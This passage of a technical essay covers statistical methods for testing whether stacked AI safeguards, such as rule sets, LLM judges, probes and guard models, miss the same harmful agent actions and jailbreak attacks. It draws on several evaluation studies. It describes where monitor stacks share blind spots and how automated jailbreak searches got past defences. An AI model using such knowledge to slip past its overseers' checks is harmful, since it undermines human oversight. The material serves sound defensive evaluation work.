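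Some test items contain text that reveals the answer. Each action in Yang's collections had a human-written description, and for 126 of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, the description included a word that revealed the threat. Yang blanked the description for the LLM judges in the main results, then tested a DeepSeek model with and without it. In the outside collection, which had 87 such actions, the model missed 5 without the description (7 if a referral to a human counts as a miss) and none with it. In a larger collection, the description made almost no difference. A judge that misses nothing can't share a miss with any other check, so one leaked field could make a stack of checks appear to have no shared misses.

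The Juliet Test Suite, a standard benchmark for static analysers, has a similar flaw. *OpenAnt* reports that the suite's filenames include the type of vulnerability. A signature scanner might ignore the filenames, but an LLM will probably read them. Evaluators should remove text that the test's builders added, but keep text that an attacker would supply, such as a package's own description, because the checks will read that text in real use.

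### Verdicts that are neither pass nor block

A check may refer an item to a human, refuse to answer, time out or return an error. Yang reports that the choice between counting referrals as catches and as misses reversed five conclusions about GPT-5.5, the judge that referred 47 actions. The first is the change in miss rate described earlier:

| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
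|---|---|---|
| The judge's own miss rate | 1.4%, the lowest | 9.8%, ordinary |
| Its phi with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons where rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Catches it added to three other judges | 21 | 13 |
| Number of independent checks that a pair including it was worth | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

"Reversed" is a strong word for the last two rows, where an apparent advantage only shrank. But in every case, counting referrals as catches made the judge with the most referrals look better. Which count is right depends on whether a human reviews the referrals and stops the attacks among them. Yang had no data on that and reported both counts.

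Refusals need similar care because they are not random. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second model judged 167 of those to be successful attacks. Counting refusals as failed attacks would have underestimated the attacks' success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences. When Yang ran the judges on another team's collection, a provider's filter blocked every response from one judge on 40 cases. Yang excluded those cases and warned that they were not missing at random.

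A timeout or error should count as whatever the deployed system would do next. If the system lets the item through, a timeout on an attack is a miss. If it blocks the item, a timeout on an attack is a catch, and a timeout on a harmless item is a false alarm. A very large malicious package could time out in both checks and count as a joint miss even though neither check reached a verdict.

Missing results can also be mistaken for clean ones. Koc and colleagues counted stale, failed and missing scans as not flagged, which affected 1,813 skills for VirusTotal, or 2.7% of the total. This has little effect on their figures for how often flags overlap, but a count of misses would wrongly include attacks the scanner never examined. Storing the raw status lets an analyst decide later whether to count these scans as not flagged or exclude them.

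### Verdicts that change between runs

A rule set gives the same input the same verdict unless someone changes the rules, but an LLM may not, even when its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from one to zero reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader, also at temperature zero, changed its verdict in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs of identical requests.

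One cause is that providers process many users' requests together. The size of each group varies with server load, which slightly changes the arithmetic, according to Thinking Machines Lab (quoted in Willison, 2025). Evaluators can also add variation by putting several items in one prompt. Three of Yang's judges received ten actions at a time, and GPT-5.5 received 90. When the three judged about 100 actions again one at a time, 6% to 12% of the verdicts changed from a miss to a catch or the reverse.

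The findings that matter most to a stack, those that only the LLM reports, can also be the least stable from run to run. Snyk scanned each project five times with each of five model configurations. Of 158 findings that matched its own scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that the scanner had not reported appeared only once. Some of these unmatched findings were false alarms, but any real flaws that only the LLM can find are also among them. A single run could therefore easily overstate or understate what the LLM adds.

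*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends that published comparisons of models use at least five runs and report the share of items whose verdict changed at least once. That share varied about 40-fold between judges. A majority vote over five runs is good for obtaining steady reference labels but poor for testing a check that will run only once in practice, because the vote is in effect a different check that requires five runs.

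Models can also change during a test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. Twelve of the switches followed a refusal, but 36 were recorded only in a field that shows which model served each call. Of the actions that should have been blocked, the older version judged 79% in the outside collection and 32% in the collection used for tuning, so a comparison between collections was partly a comparison between models. Yang had planned to keep only the majority version's verdicts, but abandoned the plan because it would have left 279 of the 560 actions.

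Logging the served model on every call catches a switch like that one, but not a change behind an unchanged name. Providers update weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing the address that customers call, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how even a dated model version can behave differently when its serving configuration changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that a model assigns to words to detect changes as small as one extra training step, but only 23% of the endpoints it could reach on one large gateway returned those probabilities. A simpler precaution is to run a fixed set of items at the start of the collection and again at the end. Conventional checks need version records too, because signature databases change constantly.

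### Why random noise lowers phi

Suppose two checks have the same weakness and both miss the same 10% of attacks, giving a phi of 1. Now let each verdict flip at random 5% of the time. Each check's miss rate rises to 14%, because there are more catches than misses to flip. The joint miss rate falls to 9.25%, because a shared miss remains only if neither verdict flips, and two catches rarely both flip. Phi drops to 0.61, although the shared weakness hasn't changed.

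Alotaibi and Ahmed correct for this by dividing phi by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between each defence's misses and its own misses on a repeat run. In the example, two runs of the same check also have a phi of 0.61, so the correction restores the value to 1. The correction becomes unreliable when there are few misses. For their strongest defence, for example, r was 0.66 in two comparisons and 0.31 in the third.

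The corrected figure helps determine whether two checks share a weakness. The uncorrected figure gives the joint miss rate of a stack that runs each check once, because noise also affects the checks during real attacks.

### How many attacks the test needs

Two independent checks that each miss 10% of 500 attacks should share about 5 misses. If a test finds 5 shared misses, the exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate, by the Clopper–Pearson method that Yang also uses, runs from 0.33% to 2.3%, or 1.6 to 11.6 attacks out of 500. If the separate miss rates really are 10%, that corresponds to a phi between −0.07 and 0.15. A phi of 0.1 would nearly double the expected joint misses, to 9.5, but 500 attacks are too few to distinguish that from independence.

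More attacks narrow the range slowly:

| Attacks | Joint misses observed | 95% interval for the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.33% to 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.61% to 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.81% to 1.2% |

The more accurate the checks are, the more attacks a test needs to measure how often both miss. If each check misses only 1% of attacks and the misses are independent, both will miss about one attack in 10,000, so it would take 50,000 attacks to produce five joint misses on average.

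Finding no joint misses is weaker evidence than it sounds. Yang found none between the rules and any LLM judge in 129 attacks from the collection used to tune the rules. The 95% interval for the joint-miss rate extends to 2.8%, or 2.3% for a one-sided limit. The rules missed 6.2% of those attacks, so if a judge missed 10%, independence would predict 0.8 joint misses and complete overlap 8. Observing none excludes complete overlap but is compatible with a phi of up to about 0.3.

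Running the same 500 attacks five times shows how steady the verdicts are, but it doesn't enlarge the sample. Harder attacks produce more misses to compare, and Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model as their main target because defences that almost never fail give no usable correlation. But an evaluator who uses harder attacks has to reweight the sample to estimate the joint miss rate for the mix of attacks that a system actually faces.

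## Calculating whether misses coincide

Yang's test of gates for AI agents contains two pairs of checks with similar miss rates and very different overlap. A set of fixed rules missed 75 of the 560 harmful actions. Two LLM judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, missed 59 each, if a referral to a human counts as a catch. Sorting the same 560 actions by both verdicts gives these counts, with Opus in both pairs:

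| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 7 | 29 |
| Only the rules (or Haiku) miss | 68 | 30 |
| Only Opus misses | 52 | 30 |
| Both catch | 433 | 471 |

If the misses were independent, the rules and Opus would share 75 × 59 / 560 = 7.9 misses on average, and the two judges would share 59 × 59 / 560 = 6.2. The actual number of shared misses is close to the expected number for the rules and Opus, but far above it for the two judges.

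### Measuring the overlap

Dividing the observed number of joint misses by the expected number gives 0.89 for the rules and Opus and 4.67 for the two judges. Estimating the joint miss rate by multiplying the two checks' miss rates is off by this factor. If one check misses half of all attacks, the ratio can't exceed 2 even if the misses overlap completely, so it is a poor way to compare a weak pair of checks with a strong one.

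Anyone deciding whether to add a second check needs the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the first check's misses that the second also misses. Opus missed 7 of the 75 actions that the rules missed, or 9.3%, slightly better than its overall miss rate of 10.5%. It missed 29 of the 59 that Haiku missed, or 49.2%, so adding Opus after Haiku would stop only about half of the actions Haiku misses. When the two checks have different overall miss rates, the conditional rate also depends on which check comes first. The rules missed 11.9% of the actions that Opus missed, compared with 13.4% overall.

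Phi, the correlation in the exact formula for the joint miss rate, comes from the four counts and the four totals:

phi = (both miss × both catch − only first misses × only second misses) / √(product of the four totals)

The phi coefficient for the rules and Opus is (7 × 433 − 68 × 52) / √(75 × 485 × 59 × 501), or about −0.02. For the two judges it is +0.43.

The *odds ratio* compares one check's odds of missing an action when the other check missed it with its odds when the other caught it. If the two checks missed independently, the ratio would be 1. Among the actions Haiku missed, Opus missed 29 and caught 30, so its odds of missing were about 1 to 1. Among the actions Haiku caught, Opus missed 30 and caught 471, so its odds were about 1 to 16. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 15.2. The same calculation for the rules and Opus gives 0.86.

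These figures describe the sample. *Fisher's exact test* measures how easily chance could have produced that sample. With the totals fixed, it treats Opus's 59 misses as scattered at random over the 560 actions and calculates how many are likely to land on the rules' 75 misses. Seven or fewer would land there 45% of the time, and the two-sided p-value is 0.84. For the two judges, the probability of 29 or more shared misses by chance is about 2 in 10 quadrillion.

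| What an analyst wants to know | Measure | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong is multiplication? | Observed / expected | 0.89 | 4.67 | 1 |
| How much of the first check's leakage will Opus also miss? | Conditional miss rate | 9.3% | 49.2% | 10.5% |
| What correlation goes into the joint-miss formula? | Phi | −0.02 | 0.43 | 0 |
| How strongly are the misses associated? | Odds ratio | 0.86 | 15.2 | 1 |
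| Could chance explain the overlap? | Fisher's p-value | 0.84 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | usually large |

### Unequal miss rates hold phi down

Phi equals 1 only if two checks miss exactly the same items, so unequal miss rates keep it below 1 even when the weaker check misses everything that the stronger one does. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the limit is:

maximum phi = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

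The maximum possible phi for the rules and Opus is 0.87, so the limit hardly matters for them. It matters a great deal for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet in the same data. GPT-5.5 missed 8 actions and Sonnet missed 95, with 5 in common. Phi couldn't have exceeded 0.27 with those miss rates, so their phi of 0.15 is less weak than it looks. Sonnet missed 62.5% of the actions GPT-5.5 missed, compared with 17% of all actions.

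Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue against using phi to judge dependence, because it reflects how close two events are to being identical. Their example is the 1892–93 smallpox epidemic in Leicester, where 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. Phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, mainly because far more people recovered than had been vaccinated.

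They prefer Yule's Q, described below, or *Cole's coefficient*, which divides the covariance by the most extreme value that the two rates allow. For a positive association, this equals phi divided by its maximum. It gives 0.83 for the smallpox data and 0.55 for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, while Haiku and Opus stay at 0.43 because their miss rates are equal. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet are therefore more strongly associated than Haiku and Opus by this measure, even though their phi is lower.

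Even when the two checks in each pair have equal miss rates, phi isn't comparable between pairs whose rates differ. *Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables* (2013) examines how such measures change with the totals when the odds ratio stays fixed. An odds ratio of 15.2 corresponds to a phi of 0.43 when both checks miss 10.5% of attacks, as Haiku and Opus do, but to only 0.11 when both miss 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also warn against comparing phi across pairs with different miss rates unless it has been normalised.

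I would keep phi to calculate one pair's joint miss rate and use the odds ratio or Cole's coefficient to compare the strength of association between pairs. But the odds ratio is unreliable when a cell is empty. The rules and Opus shared no misses in the collection used to tune the rules, so their odds ratio there is zero, the strongest negative association possible. Yet less than one joint miss would be expected even if their misses were independent. Phi for the same attacks is −0.08.

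### Yule's Q, the double-fault rate and Cohen's kappa

Research on combining classifiers uses several more names for overlap. *Yule's Q* is the odds ratio rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

Q = (odds ratio − 1) / (odds ratio + 1)

The *double-fault rate* is the share of items that both classifiers get wrong. When the items are all attacks, it is the joint miss rate. *Cohen's kappa* measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. Agreement includes attacks that both classifiers catch as well as those that both miss.

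| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus | GPT-5.5 and Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Phi | −0.02 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Yule's Q | −0.08 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Kappa equals phi when the miss rates are equal and drops below it when they differ, because two checks with different miss rates must disagree on some attacks. This drop is reasonable when deciding whether one rater could replace another, but misleading when deciding whether two checks share weaknesses. *Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables* uses kappa as its example of a statistic that does not measure association.

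The last column shows why nobody should choose a stack by Q. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet have strongly associated misses and still let through fewer attacks than the rules and Opus, since GPT-5.5 missed so few to begin with. (If nobody reviews the referrals, they jointly miss 32 actions instead of 5, and the advantage disappears.)

In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) tested whether ten diversity measures could predict how much a team of classifiers improves on its best member. In simulated teams whose members were about equally accurate and whose pairs were about equally dependent, the rank correlations between diversity and the gain from majority voting were at least 0.94 in absolute value.

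The correlations were much weaker with real classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to classify breast tumours, giving each member different measurements from the same images. The correlations between measures of diversity and the gain from majority voting were between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value, which they considered too low to be useful for prediction.

In a small example of theirs, three classifiers are each right on 18 of 30 items, and the classifiers' errors are slightly negatively correlated on average. A majority vote is right on only 17, because the errors fall two at a time on the same items. The average correlation between pairs doesn't capture this.

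The double-fault rate tended to do better than the other measures. Shipp and Kuncheva found that it was one of only two measures reasonably correlated with the accuracy of majority voting. This didn't surprise them, because the rate is already indirectly connected to that accuracy. That connection makes the result somewhat circular as a success for diversity measurement, but the rate is still useful to anyone who only wants a stack that works.

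Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, repeated the exercise with LLMs answering benchmark questions. One measure, the share of questions that a pair did not both answer correctly, had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the models' average error rate. Choosing the most "diverse" team by that measure would mostly mean choosing bad models. Some of the connection is arithmetic, because for any pair:

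average error rate = double-fault rate + ½ × disagreement rate

Haiku and Opus average 59 misses, which equals their 29 joint misses plus half of their 60 disagreements. If each model's miss rate is fixed, every joint miss avoided adds two disagreements, so the joint-miss rate and the disagreement rate can be calculated from each other. If miss rates vary, disagreement can rise just because one check has got worse. Kim therefore recommends measuring each model's accuracy first, then comparing models of similar accuracy on held-out data.

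Kim also found that a majority vote of three models beat the best of the three in 10% of teams on one benchmark, 5% on another and under 1% on the third, even though in every team some other member was right where the best one was wrong. The majority overruled a correct best member about three to four times as often as it corrected a mistaken one.

These results don't carry over directly to security stacks. If a stack blocks an action when either check flags it, a check that misses an attack can't outvote one that catches it. With two checks, the stack's miss rate on attacks is exactly the double-fault rate, the share of attacks that both checks miss. That leaves only false alarms for a diversity measure to predict, and those need to be counted separately.

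With three checks, the evaluator has to count the attacks that all three miss, because pairwise figures are not enough even for this rule. Suppose each check misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and each pair shares 10 misses, so that every pairwise phi is zero. The shared misses could be the same 10 attacks for every pair, so that 10 get past all three checks, or 30 different attacks, so that none does. If the checks were fully independent, the expected number would be one.

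### Overlap as a number of layers

Yang proposes a measure that may be easier to explain to someone who thinks in layers. It converts the joint miss rate into the number of independent checks that would produce it, if each had the stack's geometric mean miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

The geometric mean of two miss rates is the square root of their product. For the rules and Opus it is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560 = 0.0125, so the score is ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06. For Haiku and Opus the score is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. Two independent checks would score exactly 2. The rules and Opus therefore miss together slightly less often than multiplication predicts, while adding the second judge to the first is worth about a third of an independent check. Both scores have considerable sampling error,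 with Yang's exact 95% intervals running from 1.72 to 2.48 for the first pair and from 1.16 to 1.49 for the second.

Complete overlap gives a score of 1 only when the miss rates are equal. In general, the joint miss rate under complete overlap is the smaller of the miss rates, which puts the floor at:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

The floor is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, but it rises quickly as the miss rates diverge. Yang also tested a crude blocklist that missed 86% of the attacks, and its floor with the various judges was 1.83 to 1.88. A score of 1.9 for such a pair is barely above the worst possible result, though it could be mistaken for a sign of two nearly independent layers. Yang reports the floor beside each score, along with the score's position between the floor and the number of checks, expressed as a fraction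 where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence. This fraction is 0.32 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus.

The number of equivalent layers has no point estimate when a test finds no joint misses, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A higher number also doesn't necessarily mean better protection. Two independent checks that each miss half of all attacks score 2 and let 25% through, while two checks that miss the same 1% of attacks score 1 and let 1% through. I'd report the joint miss rate first and use the equivalent layers to explain it.

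### Why "not significant" doesn't mean independent

The p-value of 0.84 for the rules and Opus does not prove that their misses are independent. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes reading a large p-value this way as a common and long-recognised mistake in the life sciences. A large p-value shows a lack of evidence for a difference, which can also happen when the difference is real but the sample is too small.

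In the worked table, with 75 and 59 misses in 560 attacks, Fisher's test would have given a p-value above the usual 5% threshold for any number of joint misses from 4 to 13. Thirteen joint misses would be 65% more than expected if the two checks missed attacks independently, and the stack would let through 2.3% of attacks instead of 1.4%.

An *equivalence test* assumes that the departure from independence is large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule this out. The analyst must first choose the smallest departure that would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual version, two one-sided tests, which uses this smallest effect of interest to set an upper and a lower bound. One test has to reject values at or above the upper bound, and the other has to reject values at or below the lower one. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence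 interval lies between the bounds.

Yang wrote down such a test in advance for the rules and each of four judges. The main bound was an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2. For the rules and Opus, that corresponds to between about 4.5 and 13 joint misses, so it is not especially strict. The intervals were:

| Rules paired with | 90% interval for the odds ratio | Inside 0.5 to 2? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 | No |
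| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 | No |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 | No |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 | No |

For all but Sonnet, the test had no realistic chance of passing, because the interval would have been too wide even with an observed odds ratio of exactly 1. By a standard approximation, the test would need about 1,600 attacks to have an 80% chance of passing at the rules' and Opus's miss rates, even if their misses were independent. Sonnet passed when referrals counted as misses (p = 0.046), but not after a correction for testing four pairs (p = 0.184).

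Yang had also set a looser bound, a phi between −0.30 and 0.30, and all four pairs passed it. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, the pair of judges with an odds ratio of about 8.6, passed it too. Yang had included pairs of judges as a control and had said beforehand that the bound would certify nothing if an obviously associated pair could pass it, so the second test also failed. This pair's phi can't exceed 0.27 even with complete overlap, so no amount of overlap could have put it outside the bound. Anyone setting an equivalence bound on phi should first calculate the maximum possible phi.

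Yang wrote the advance plan after analysing an earlier set of verdicts and already knew their odds ratios, so the plan was not blind, as Yang acknowledges. One of those ratios, 2.19, was outside the main bound, and Yang kept the bound anyway. That makes it harder to suspect that Yang chose the bounds so the results would pass, and the results did not pass.

Only the upper bound matters to a defender, because fewer joint misses than expected is good news. The interval for the rules and Opus stops at 1.79, which is some evidence against a doubling of the odds. But this is a different test from the one Yang planned, it doesn't correct for testing several pairs, and pooling the collections may understate the association. In the outside collection, the rules missed 46 of 87 attacks and Opus missed only one, so combining it with the others lowers the overall odds ratio. When Yang estimated a common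 odds ratio within the three collections, it rose from 0.86 to 2.18, though that was not significantly different from 1 either (p = 0.17). Yang concludes that the test detected no association and did not establish independence, which seems right.

### Estimating joint misses without labels

Labels are expensive, and two statistical methods appear to offer a way around them.

*Capture–recapture* comes from counting animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, catches a second batch and uses the share of marked fish in it to estimate how many live in the lake. Here, each check's catches play the part of a batch. Suppose people have confirmed every flagged attack but nobody has looked at the unflagged items. The estimate of the attacks that both checks missed is:

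estimated joint misses = only first catches × only second catches / both catch

For the rules and Opus, this gives 52 × 68 / 433 = 8.2, close to the true 7. For Haiku and Opus, it gives 30 × 30 / 471 = 1.9, but the true number is 29.

Rearranging the formula for the odds ratio shows that the true number of joint misses equals this estimate multiplied by the odds ratio. The estimate is close to accurate for the rules and Opus because their odds ratio is near 1, but it is too low by a factor of about 15 for the two judges because their odds ratio is 15.2. An analyst can't tell which case applies without knowing the odds ratio, and calculating the odds ratio requires the true number of joint misses.

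A third check helps somewhat, because the analyst can then allow for an association between each pair of checks. The analyst still has to assume that the odds ratio between two checks is the same among the attacks the third catches as among those it misses. That assumption can fail when some attacks are hard for all three checks, which is the case the calculation is meant to detect.

*Latent-class analysis*, which medical researchers use when no test for a disease is definitive, works without confirmed flags. It treats each item's true status as unknown and estimates the share of harmful items, the miss rates and the false-alarm rates that best fit the pattern of verdicts.

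Two checks run on one set of items don't provide enough information to estimate the checks' error rates. The four combinations of verdicts give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of harmful items and two error rates for each check. The Hui–Walter method adds a second set of items with a different share of harmful ones, such as packages from new publishers alongside packages from established ones. That gives six independent proportions and six unknowns. According to *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, the method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations, that the populations differ in prevalence, and that the tests are independent given the true status. For security checks, the last assumption means that misses are independent among harmful items and false alarms are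 independent among harmless ones.

Allowing the misses to be correlated adds a seventh unknown. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) found that adding a term for dependence left too little information for a unique solution, and they developed an algorithm to limit the number of parameters. With three checks and one set of items, a model that assumes independence has seven unknowns to estimate from seven proportions, which leaves no information for testing that assumption.

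If the checks tend to miss the same items, a statistical model that assumes independence will underestimate their miss rates. If we assume for simplicity that Haiku and Opus raised no false alarms, the model would count nearly all of their 29 joint misses as harmless items, because neither judge flagged them. It would then estimate each judge's miss rate at 6.0% instead of 10.5%.

More checks provide more information, and newer models can include some dependence between them. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding beforehand which tests are dependent, ideally from knowledge of how they work. Tests may be dependent because they measure the same thing or because they all do better on severe cases. The second reason is the medical counterpart of shared difficulty. The paratuberculosis study of sheep and goats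 assumed dependence between two antibody tests because they detect the same biological process, and it forced all its dependence terms to be positive. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, common models of this type need constraints to keep the estimated probabilities between zero and one, and simple formulas for those constraints rarely exist for more than two tests.

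Veterinarians know that two antibody tests look for the same antibodies, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a signature scanner and an LLM. The analyst is trying to learn how far their misses coincide, so an estimate that assumes independence presupposes the answer. These methods are more useful for trying a range of assumed odds ratios to see how much the estimated joint misses depend on them.

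Reviewers can estimate how many malicious items every check missed, without assuming that the checks fail independently, by labelling a random sample of the items that no check flagged. If a registry has 60,000 unflagged packages and reviewers find no malware in 1,000 chosen at random, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.3%, or 180 malicious packages. That leaves a wide margin, and the limit holds only if the reviewers can recognise the malware.

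## Separating hard cases from shared weaknesses

In Yang's test, Haiku and Opus missed the same 29 of the 560 harmful actions, when about 6 shared misses would be expected if their errors were independent. The two judges may share a weakness, such as a gap in their training data. If so, replacing one with a check that lacks the weakness would stop some of the 29. But those actions may instead be hard to recognise as harmful, and an equally accurate replacement would then miss many of the same ones. In that case, the defender needs better evidence about the actions rather than another judge.

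### How mixing easy and hard attacks creates a correlation

Suppose 800 attacks are easy and 200 are hard. Two checks each miss 5% of the easy attacks and 50% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group:

| | Easy attacks | Hard attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Only the first misses | 38 | 50 | 88 |
| Only the second misses | 38 | 50 | 88 |
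| Both catch | 722 | 50 | 772 |
| Phi | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1 | 5.2 |

The two checks' misses are uncorrelated within each group but correlated when the groups are pooled. Each check misses 140 attacks in total, so multiplying the overall miss rates predicts 19.6 joint misses, but the actual number is 52.

If the two checks also share a weakness that lets 75 of the hard attacks past both, while each check still misses 100 hard attacks, the number of attacks missed by both rises to 77. Replacing the second check with one that has the same miss rate in each group but lacks the weakness would bring that number back down to 52. Reducing it further would require a check that catches more of the hard attacks, or one for which different attacks are hard.

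In this version there are 57.4 more joint misses than would be expected if the checks failed independently. The mix of easy and hard attacks accounts for 32.4 of them, or 56%, and the shared weakness for the other 25. This split is easy to calculate because the example states which attacks are hard. With real attacks, the analyst has to estimate which ones are hard, and the split depends heavily on how they do it.

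### Analysing each collection separately

The simplest approach is to group attacks by something known in advance, such as type or source. The correlation (phi) between Haiku and Opus was 0.60, 0.38 and 0.49 within Yang's three collections and 0.43 overall, so differences between the collections did not create it.

The *Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio* combines the groups into one figure without mixing their attacks. With n as the number of attacks in a group, and each sum running over the groups, it is:

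common odds ratio = Σ(both miss × both catch / n) / Σ(only first misses × only second misses / n)

In the example without a shared weakness, the pooled odds ratio is 5.2, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1. With the shared weakness, the pooled ratio is 15.5 and the common ratio is 6.1. Grouping attacks by difficulty removes the part of the association that comes from mixing easy and hard attacks and leaves the rest.

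For Haiku and Opus, grouping by collection lowers the odds ratio only from 15.2 to 12.8. For the rules paired with each judge, grouping raises the ratio in all four cases, for example from 0.72 to 1.74 with Sonnet and from 1.19 to 2.10 with Haiku. The outside collection was hard for the rules but not for the judges, and pooling collections that are hard for different checks can hide an association as well as create one. But none of the four common odds ratios differs significantly from 1 (p = 0.12 to 0.50).

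A single common ratio is also misleading if the groups' ratios differ greatly. Yang tested for this and found a significant difference in one of the ten pairs, GPT-5.5 and Opus. This may be because the mixture of model versions that produced Opus's verdicts varied between collections.

### Scoring difficulty by other checks' errors

Each collection still contains both easy and hard attacks. A finer method is to score each attack by the share of other checks that missed it, then compare the two checks under study on attacks with similar scores. The score must exclude both of those checks, or it would include the result it is supposed to explain.

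Yang used this method to estimate how much of the excess joint misses between judges came from difficulty. The answer varied by a factor of two, depending on which checks scored the attacks and how referrals to a human counted (95% intervals in brackets):

| Checks that score difficulty | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% (45.0–62.7%) | 61.8% (54.9–68.7%) |
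| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% (21.3–42.3%) | 48.1% (39.7–56.6%) |

Yang argues that the figures are lower because the rules' misses carry little information about which attacks are hard for the judges, and so add noise to the score. Using only judges can instead inflate the figures, because if all four share a blind spot, the other two will also miss the attacks in it and the method will label those attacks hard. Yang earlier claimed that difficulty explained at least 47%, but withdrew the claim because the estimate depended so much on the choice of checks. The intervals in the table cover only sampling error, not uncertainty about that choice.

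Yang also ran the checks on another team's collection of risky command-line code, where every check missed most cases. When referrals counted as catches, difficulty explained 58% to 69% of the excess joint misses between judges and 76% to 91% of those between the rules and a judge. Those estimates relied on even fewer other checks.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that comparing only similar checks can hide a weakness they share. They trained 40 random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they used only the random forests to estimate how hard each case was, the models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated, even though the models all worked the same way. The correlation appeared once they added other kinds of model to the estimate. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's models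 on exam questions.

Difficulty can look unimportant when it is measured with checks that are too different from the pair being compared. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLMs choose the better of two responses. They adjusted the correlation among six leading commercial models for difficulty, measured by the errors of smaller open-weight models. The correlation barely changed on one dataset, from 0.465 to 0.467, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The first result is weak evidence that difficulty hardly matters, because the commercial models' errors on that dataset had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the open-weight models' errors. The open-weight models' mistakes are therefore a poor guide to what the commercial models find hard.

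### Fitting a difficulty for every attack

A *random-intercept model* estimates a difficulty for each attack instead of sorting attacks into groups. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted one to their jailbreak results. The attacks aimed at 100 harmful behaviours, each a type of request that the model should refuse. For safeguard d and behaviour i, the model is:

log(P(miss) / (1 − P(miss))) = α_d + u_i

Here α_d describes how weak the safeguard is in general, and u_i, the random intercept, describes how hard it is to stop attacks aimed at that behaviour. u_i is the same for every safeguard. The model assumes that the u_i values are normally distributed and that, once u_i is fixed, the safeguards miss independently. The fitted model therefore predicts the phi that difficulty alone would produce, which the analyst can compare with the observed phi. Medical researchers use similar random effects for patient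 characteristics that affect several diagnostic tests, according to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

Some correlation will usually remain by chance after adjusting for difficulty, even if difficulty is the only thing the checks share. To account for this, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) simulates data in which one underlying trait causes all the agreement and analyzes it the same way. It flags a pair only if the remaining correlation is larger than in 95% of the simulations.

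The random-intercept model assumes a single difficulty scale for all checks. This is reasonable for two similar LLM judges but doubtful for an LLM and a rule set, because the attacks that are hard for each to detect may be quite different.

### Seven safeguards and a baseline of 0.620

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for unusual text in the prompt
- two probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity
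- a separate guard model that judges prompts and responses
- an added prompt that encourages refusals
- a method that answers several altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority

The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training. The researchers repeated the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. An automated search attacked each safeguard separately on all 100 behaviours, and they ran the whole process three times with different random seeds.

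They also ran the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, so any correlation between those runs must come from something else, such as some behaviours being easier to elicit than others. The three pairs of runs had phis of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. A phi of 0.6 between two safeguards is therefore not strong evidence of a shared weakness.

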